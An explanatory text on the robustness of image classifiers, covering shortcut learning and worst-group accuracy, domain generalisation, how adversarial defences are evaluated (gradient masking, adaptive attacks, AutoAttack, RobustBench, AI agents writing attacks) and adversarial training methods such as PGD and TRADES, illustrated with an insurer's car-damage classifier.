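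*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well published image encoders mark which pixels belong to which object from new viewpoints. CLIP and the DINO family, which learns from pictures without labels, were the most robust, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme angles. The ranking might differ for classification. Thin objects were especially difficult, so scratches may also be hard to detect.

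### How an average hides the rare combinations

A shortcut does little harm to average accuracy as long as most test pictures contain it. The best-known demonstration uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

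The bird's type and the background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ pictures in g)

Here are some invented counts for 1,000 test pictures with roughly the same proportions:

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 720 | 713 | 99% |
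| Landbird on water | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Waterbird on water | 225 | 216 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

The average accuracy is 97.2%, but the worst-group accuracy is 60%. If all four groups became equally common in use, the same classifier's average accuracy would drop to 85%. A program that used only the background would still be right on 945 of the 1,000 pictures, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. With only 15 waterbirds on land, each picture changes that group's accuracy by almost 7 points, so testers need to collect extra pictures of the rare combinations.

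Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem could not be detected from training accuracy. An insurer's classifier could have the same problem if most of its training pictures of damaged cars came from workshops and most of those of undamaged cars came from driveways. Customers who photographed real damage at home would then be at risk of having their cars classified as undamaged.

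### Varied pictures and special training methods

The most direct remedy is to break the link between shortcut and label in the training set. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than an ordinarily trained network, but did worse on unmodified photographs. Developers can also use augmentation, which automatically distorts training pictures, but this helps mainly with the distortions included in training. Li and colleagues trained a large model on their own six distortions, and its accuracy on sticker pictures rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. They don't recommend this as a remedy, since the model probably learned tricks specific to those distortions. They also cite earlier evidence that some augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled the damage in that test.

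Another option is to keep the pictures and change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

As before, θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The sum is over the n_g training pictures in group g. In principle, slightly better results on thousands of other birds can no longer offset failures on 56 waterbirds.

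In practice, a large network soon fits every training picture. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so there is hardly any difference between them for the method to act on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by strongly penalising large weights or by ending training after a single pass. The table gives test accuracies on Waterbirds in per cent.

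| Limit on fitting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Only one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The limits that made group DRO work also made ordinary training far worse for the rare group, because an ordinarily trained network that can't fit every picture fails on the rare ones first.

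Group DRO requires a group label for every training picture, so somebody has to guess the shortcut in advance. Even a rough guess can help. In a test with celebrity faces, hair colour was the label and gender was the shortcut. When Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. But group DRO would not correct a shortcut unrelated to any of the chosen groups.

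Kirichenko and colleagues found a method that needs less computation by examining what an ordinarily trained network had learned. They trained one on a version of Waterbirds without any rare combinations. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained only that layer, using a small set with equal numbers from each group.

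On the usual version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO. Their ordinary network started from a higher level than Sagawa and colleagues' because the two teams trained differently. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. If the usual combinations of bird and background persisted, the repaired classifier would make about three times as many errors as the original. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely the backgrounds are to change and how much an insurer cares about fairness to customers in the rare group.

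Retraining the last layer can't remove a shortcut from the layers below it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use synthetic pictures to separate object from background inside models such as CLIP. Their method exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with no rare combinations of bird and background in the training data. This is useful if an insurer has no pictures of the rare group, but the shortcut in Waterbirds is known in advance, which may not be true of the insurer's data.

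### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

A classifier may also have to work in a place that nobody has pictures from yet. Domain generalisation methods train on several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and try to learn what these have in common. By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, but their inventors had tested them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out one environment at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in all.

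They concluded that ordinary training, done carefully, was as good as the best methods. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, it reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier result. On PACS, which includes sketches and paintings, the figures were 85.7% and 84.5%. Part of this advantage came from using a larger network than many earlier researchers had. This supports the main point that apparent progress had often come from differences in set-up.

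Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also criticised how researchers chose settings such as the learning rate. Picking the settings that work best in the new environment uses information that a real user would not have. It is fairer to leave out each training environment in turn and choose the settings that do best on average in the ones left out. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend this procedure for ordinary training with a limit on the network's complexity, based on theory and DomainBed results. An insurer could do the same by leaving out one region or one type of phone at a time.

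Ordinary training can be hard to beat and still perform poorly. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists an accuracy of only 46.1% for ordinary training on DomainBed's wildlife pictures, which come from the cameras that Beery's group studied.

### Has CLIP learned to generalise, or seen the test before?

The biggest improvements came from training on far more pictures. To judge them, researchers have to allow for the fact that a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted pictures rises roughly in a straight line with accuracy on ordinary ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model lies above that line:

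effective robustness = A_Q − β(A_P)

A_P is the model's accuracy on ordinary test pictures, A_Q is its accuracy on shifted ones, and β(A_P) is the accuracy on shifted pictures that the line predicts. Suppose that networks with 75% accuracy on photographs typically reach 50% on sketches. A model that reaches 75% on photographs and 62% on sketches has an effective robustness of 12 points. A model that improves on both tests but stays on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

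CLIP did remarkably well on tests designed to be unfamiliar to ImageNet networks, such as sketches of ImageNet objects. But CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures, which might include very similar sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train an open version of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The model classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those least like anything in the collection.

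Researchers tested whether CLIP succeeds mainly because its training data contains close copies of the test pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every picture from CLIP's web training data that was even more similar to the test picture. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures did only slightly worse on the corresponding tests, so close copies can't explain most of CLIP's success.

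The dispute is now about whether web-trained models were trained on similar kinds of images. Li and colleagues argue that they were, because the training data included blurred images, compressed images and drawings, even if it did not include the particular test pictures. Both findings can be true, because removing the closest matches to a sketch of a violin may leave many less similar drawings in the collection. On the distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be new, the best web-trained models still did far better than older ImageNet networks. But those models were also much larger and newer in design, so the comparison does not show how much the web pictures contributed. The distinction matters less to an insurer than to a theorist, because an insurer benefits from a model's familiarity with bad phone photographs however the model acquired it.

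More data does not remove shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on pictures of city and country cars with two possible shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

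On this test, worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with model size (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1) and a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages come from different sets of models, so they are not enough to support Sarridis and colleagues' claim that filtering alone explains the gap. However, models of the same design also did better when trained on the filtered collection.

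### Whether resistance to small perturbations helps

A classifier trained to withstand changes of 8 brightness levels is not guaranteed to withstand a new background, which can change pixel values by 100 levels or more. The training could still help with blurred images if it also stopped the classifier from relying on fine texture, which blur destroys. But it does little to penalise using a lake to identify the bird in front of it, because the lake is just as recognisable after a change of 8 levels.

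*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of the multimodal model LLaVA, each with a different image encoder built to resist attacks. The test picture showed a table with a vase of flowers, blurred as if seen through frosted glass. At the mildest of five blur levels, all three versions described it correctly. At the fourth, none mentioned the flowers, and one described a window with a view of trees. The encoders' resistance to attacks did not prevent errors under heavy blur, but a few example descriptions can't show whether they made fewer or more errors than ordinary encoders would.

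Resistance to ordinary image damage does not protect a model against attacks. The multimodal models that Saxena and colleagues tested, including several Qwen models, often coped well with strong noise and compression. Yet the attack by Nie and colleagues usually fooled Qwen 3.5, a newer model from the same family.

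## How resistance to adversarial images is tested

A claim that a classifier resists attacks usually means that attacks on it failed on many of the test images. An attack may fail because no change within the allowed limit would fool the classifier, or only because the search missed one. Confirming that none exists requires ruling out every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this is computationally intractable in general, even for a network with a single layer.

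Testers therefore run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. In this example, the classifier labels all ten invented pictures correctly before any attack. A cross marks each picture that it mislabels under attack.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
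|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Either attack | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

An attacker can try both attacks on each picture and keep whichever works, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 30%. It could be zero, because a third attack might succeed on pictures 8, 9 and 10. A developer who ran only attack A would report 60%, and one who averaged the two attacks would report 55%, both of which are too high.

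### Gradient masking

Some defences make attacks fail without removing the errors that the attacks exploit, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient of the loss is zero and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, though, and a change of a few levels can push a value across a rounding boundary and change the network's input by 32.

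Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can cause it, and a way round each:

- The defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The tester runs the defence as it is but calculates the slopes as if a similar, smooth step had taken its place.
- The defence is random, so the slope from one run is misleading. The tester averages the slopes over many runs, much as Athalye's group had averaged over camera angles for the 3D-printed turtle.
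- The defence passes the picture through so many repeated calculations that the slopes shrink to nothing or explode. The tester rewrites the problem in terms of other variables whose slopes behave.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. The defences' developers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the attack limits that the developers had set. They could not weaken the claims for the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

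One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network weaker. There was already a sign of trouble in the developers' own results, where images made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than under the supposedly stronger white-box attack.

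That is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

1. An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
4. Random guessing finds errors where a gradient search finds none.
5. A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

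None of these five signs should appear if the gradient attack is working. For example, an attacker with no limit on the changes could replace a picture of a dented door with a different picture. But the absence of all five signs proves little. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

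### Attacks designed for one defence

The usual advice after 2018 was to test defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They got past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences.

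Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. It does show that a developer's claim to have used an adaptive attack gave little assurance that the defence had been well tested. The developers had mostly made ordinary mistakes, and Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to exploit them. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other developers stopped the search for an adversarial image after a few dozen steps, or never repeated it from new starting points. Some had the attack maximise a quantity only loosely related to whether the classifier chose a wrong label, so even a perfect search could have failed.

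Several evaluations had also relied on transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly test a claim of 50% robust accuracy. When developers combined a new defence with adversarial training, training against a weak attack left the network vulnerable, and testing with that attack failed to reveal the vulnerability.

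One of the thirteen defences was so random that, when given the same unaltered image of a digit repeatedly, it misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore have caused an error just by resubmitting the image.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for every defence takes expertise and time, and the results depend on who does it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard minimum test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds.

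The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with long steps, and whenever progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far.

The second is the same search with a different loss, which deals with an odd form of masking. Take the scores of the driver's photograph, 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and multiply them all by 100. The label stays the same for this and every other picture, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of "repairable dent" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the slope of the usual loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein's loss avoids this by using a ratio of score differences. In its simplest form, for a correctly classified picture, it is

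−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

For the driver's photograph, this gives −(3.0 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 0.5) = −0.8, and the value is still −0.8 after the multiplication. The attack tries to raise this value above zero, where the label changes. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again targeting nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search described earlier. It uses no gradients, so it still works on many defences that mask them.

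Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Results for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at a budget of about 8/255, show why the suite needs a variety of attacks. All figures are percentages.

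| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, usual loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| B | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| C | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| D | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Network C had no robustness, but testing it with only the first attack would have made it seem nearly invulnerable. On network D, FAB found no adversarial images, and the gradient-free attack was the most effective.

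RobustBench is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. Under Croce and colleagues' published rules, a network must have gradients that are not generally zero, must always give the same answer for the same picture, and must not run its own search before answering. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust, and no standard test works reliably on them. The rules exclude some methods that might be useful, including randomised ones, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible bias.

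RobustBench's organisers run AutoAttack themselves on each network, with fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They rank the networks by robust accuracy and mark those trained on extra data. If an outside attack gets a lower figure, they list that too, and they flag networks for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. RobustBench is still the usual reference, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) drew on it for all 186 of its adversarially trained models.

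### What a fixed suite misses

Network D in the table uses a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the picture change the loss abruptly. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked what seems to be much the same network at nearly the same budget, but averaged the slopes over 20,000 random changes at every step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The difference illustrates why Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test. Because a public suite is a fixed target, developers can also end up tuning a defence to it, even unintentionally.

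Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the budget. Suppose the smallest changes that fool one classifier on five pictures are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 brightness levels, and those that fool another are 1, 1, 6, 7 and 9. The first has a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 2 and 0% at a budget of 5, while the second has 60% at both.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. They run several minimum-norm attacks on each picture and keep the smallest successful change. They chose the mix of attacks by starting with none and repeatedly adding computation where it improved the results most per unit of computation. They built the mix on 17 networks and checked it on 13 others. They cover the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, as well as ℓ0, which counts the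 altered values, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

With the largest allowance, 12,000 passes through the network per picture, the new method's curves were at least as close to the best known attack results as AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 networks under ℓ2 and 10 of 13 under ℓ∞. But at the standard ℓ∞ budget, the new method matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. An insurer that cares only about that budget gains little from the new method.

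The stronger argument for curves is that rankings change with the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable, because at tiny budgets a ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. Rankings also depended on the norm. The network that came first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

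A test that uses only gradient attacks can't be trusted on defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack is safer for those defences because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Random changes and chosen changes

All of these tests ask whether a harmful change exists. A different question is how often a change that nobody has chosen would do harm. Probabilistic robustness measures this for a picture x with label y:

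PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution

Testers estimate the probability that a classifier labels an image correctly after a random change. They draw many changes from a distribution, such as uniform noise of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value, apply each one to the image, and count the right answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained models on this measure. These are their results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

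| Training | Clean accuracy | Right under noise up to 0.03 | Right under noise up to 0.12 | Right under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

The ordinary network kept 97.64% of its correct answers under mild noise but none under attack. Szegedy's group had found a similar contrast with handwritten digits.

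Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise alone. But their noise results count only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise. Multiplying these results by the network's accuracy on clean pictures gives the share of all pictures it classifies correctly both with and without noise. Under mild noise, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. Under noise four times as strong, it is about 45% for the ordinary network and 80% for the adversarially trained one. Whether adversarial training helps therefore depends on how noisy the photographs are.

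For an insurer, the average-case figure applies to honest customers, provided that the random changes resemble those caused by phones and compression, which uniform noise does only roughly. The worst-case figure applies to a claimant who can search for a harmful change. Many situations lie in between. Suppose each retake of a photograph has an independent 2% chance of getting a wrong label. A customer who can submit up to 20 retakes until one is accepted then has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of getting at least one wrong label.

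### Can AI agents do the testing?

A language model might be able to automate adaptive attacks by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that such attacks need an expert and cannot be automated, but they had fixed attack suites in mind. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *AutoAdvExBench*, using 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidier ones written as exercises for students. An AI agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on them fell below half its accuracy on the originals.

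The agent that broke the most published defences was built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51 (21%), and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18, but fewer of the published defences. General-purpose coding agents, without the four-stage procedure that Carlini and colleagues had set up, broke none.

The best agent's failures are more informative than its score. It got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, and obtained gradients for only 22 of those. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. These were mostly failures of software engineering, at which AI models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the scores are best treated as out of date. The attacks already cost only about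 $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a buyer could request a tailored attack as a routine check, though an agent's failed attempt would still give only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

### What a test report should state

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make specific claims that others can test, stating the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. An insurer buying a classifier also needs details such as the number of pictures tested. If robust accuracy is around 50%, the 95% margin of error from randomly selecting pictures is about 10 percentage points with 100 pictures and 3 points with 1,000. This margin doesn't cover errors that the attacks missed.

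The report also needs results for the same network trained without the defence. Bunzel observes that a clean accuracy of 84% could reflect a loss of 2 points or of 10, and that a buyer might accept only the smaller loss. Published figures are often not enough to calculate the loss, and for 94 of the 186 models Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design instead. Testing the undefended network also helps check the attack, because if a strong attack at a budget of 8/255 can't fool it, something is probably wrong with the test.

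For the invented damage classifier, a minimal report might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows the network and the defence, edits the image file, and wants any wrong label |
| Budget | ℓ∞, 4/255 and 8/255, applied at 224 × 224 pixels |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus an adaptive attack by an outside team; a picture counts as an error if either succeeds |
| Sample | 1,000 photographs drawn at random from last year's claims |
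| Clean accuracy | 91% |
| Robust accuracy | At most 63% at 4/255 and 44% at 8/255 |
| Same network, undefended | Clean accuracy 95%; robust accuracy 0% at both budgets |

The developer should also supply code that an outsider can run. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of 211 papers on defences with published code, and could reproduce only 46.

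## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier while it learns and training it on the pictures that fool it. No other defence has held up as well under strong tests. Both defences that Athalye's group could not weaken in 2018 used it, as do all the top networks on RobustBench. However, training takes much longer, and the classifier nearly always makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

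### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with a min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E is the average over labelled pictures. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss were low at the true maximum for a picture, no allowed change could fool the network on it. But PGD only estimates the maximum, so training with it doesn't guarantee that the network will resist every allowed change.

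For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, one training step went as follows:

1. The computer drew a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. It moved each picture to a random starting point within the budget.
3. It took seven PGD steps of 2 levels each against the network's current weights, raising the loss for the correct label.
4. It calculated the loss on the altered pictures, still with their original labels, and the slope of that loss for every weight.
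5. It moved each weight slightly in the direction that lowered the loss.

Suppose the driver's photograph is in the batch. Unaltered, it gets a probability of 0.82 for "repairable dent" and a loss of about 0.2, so ordinary training would change the weights little. After the attack, the probability might be 0.30 and the loss 1.2, so training would change the weights more. The next time the photograph comes up, the computer has to attack it again, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer work.

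Lowering the loss on one altered picture may not lower the worst loss within the budget, since a different change may become the worst one. By Danskin's theorem, it does lower the worst loss if the step is small enough, the loss is smooth, and the attack has found the true maximum. The last two conditions don't quite hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training anyway.

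Attacking every picture with the ten PGD steps now common makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Mądry and colleagues also tried training with the one-step attack, but at the full budget the network learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that this attack produces, and PGD still fooled it. Later fast methods did better. RobustBench lists two with robust accuracies of 43.2% and 43.9%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' own network.

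Network size also affects how much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training had made them accurate. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack has since lowered that figure only to 44.0%, so the original estimate was fairly accurate.

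### TRADES and its weighting term

Mądry and colleagues' objective gives developers no direct way to say how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that robust error has two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an allowed change would push over the boundary into another class. Based on RobustBench figures, Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, for a total of 56.0%.

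Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. Writing p(x) for the network's list of class probabilities, it minimises

E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max over δ of L(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities from its prediction on the clean picture, whether or not that prediction was correct. The method adds a tiny random change to the picture before running PGD, because this difference is at its minimum on the clean picture and the slope there is zero. If the driver's photograph has an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a second term of 0.6, the total is 0.8 with β = 1 and 3.8 with β = 6. With β = 6, the second term has nearly all the influence on the weights.

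Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β, which they write as 1/λ. The results are percentages under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. A larger CIFAR-10 network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy to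 53.1%.

### More training pictures and the current scores

The second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so developers can calculate it on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a way to use unlabelled images in both terms. A network trained in the standard way labels them, and the robust network then trains on them together with the original images.

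Developers can also make the extra pictures with an image generator. RobustBench lists several versions of one large network design, WideResNet-70-16, trained on different pictures. Each robust accuracy is the lowest percentage that any known attack has produced at 8/255.

| Year | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2020 | Plus extra photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 |
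| 2021 | Plus 1 million generated pictures | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| 2021 | Plus 100 million generated pictures | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023 | Plus 50 million pictures from better generators | 93.3 | 70.7 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which cannot be achieved by increasing β. The training recipes also changed, so the images don't account for the whole gain. But accuracy jumped between 2021 and 2023 with half as many images, which suggests that their quality matters more than their number.

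Small networks also benefit from training with generated images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent training methods on PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a 2020 method reaches 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% robust accuracy, and a 2023 method reaches 81.9% and 49.4%. RobustBench lists the same architecture at 87.4% and 58.5% after training with 100 million generated images.

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how best to divide computation between network size and number of training images. They trained networks of eight sizes on sets of generated images that varied in size and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their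 largest network used 300 million generated images and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

That is still the best reliable result on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. A version of the same network scores higher, at 75.28%, with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Bunzel reports that figure as the top score in VanillaBench, the comparison of robust and ordinary models that appeared in July 2026. But the figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack that calculates slopes as if the add-on were a smooth step lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the add-on. On another network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same attack lowered it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench has revised a MeanSparse result from 44.78% to 42.25%.

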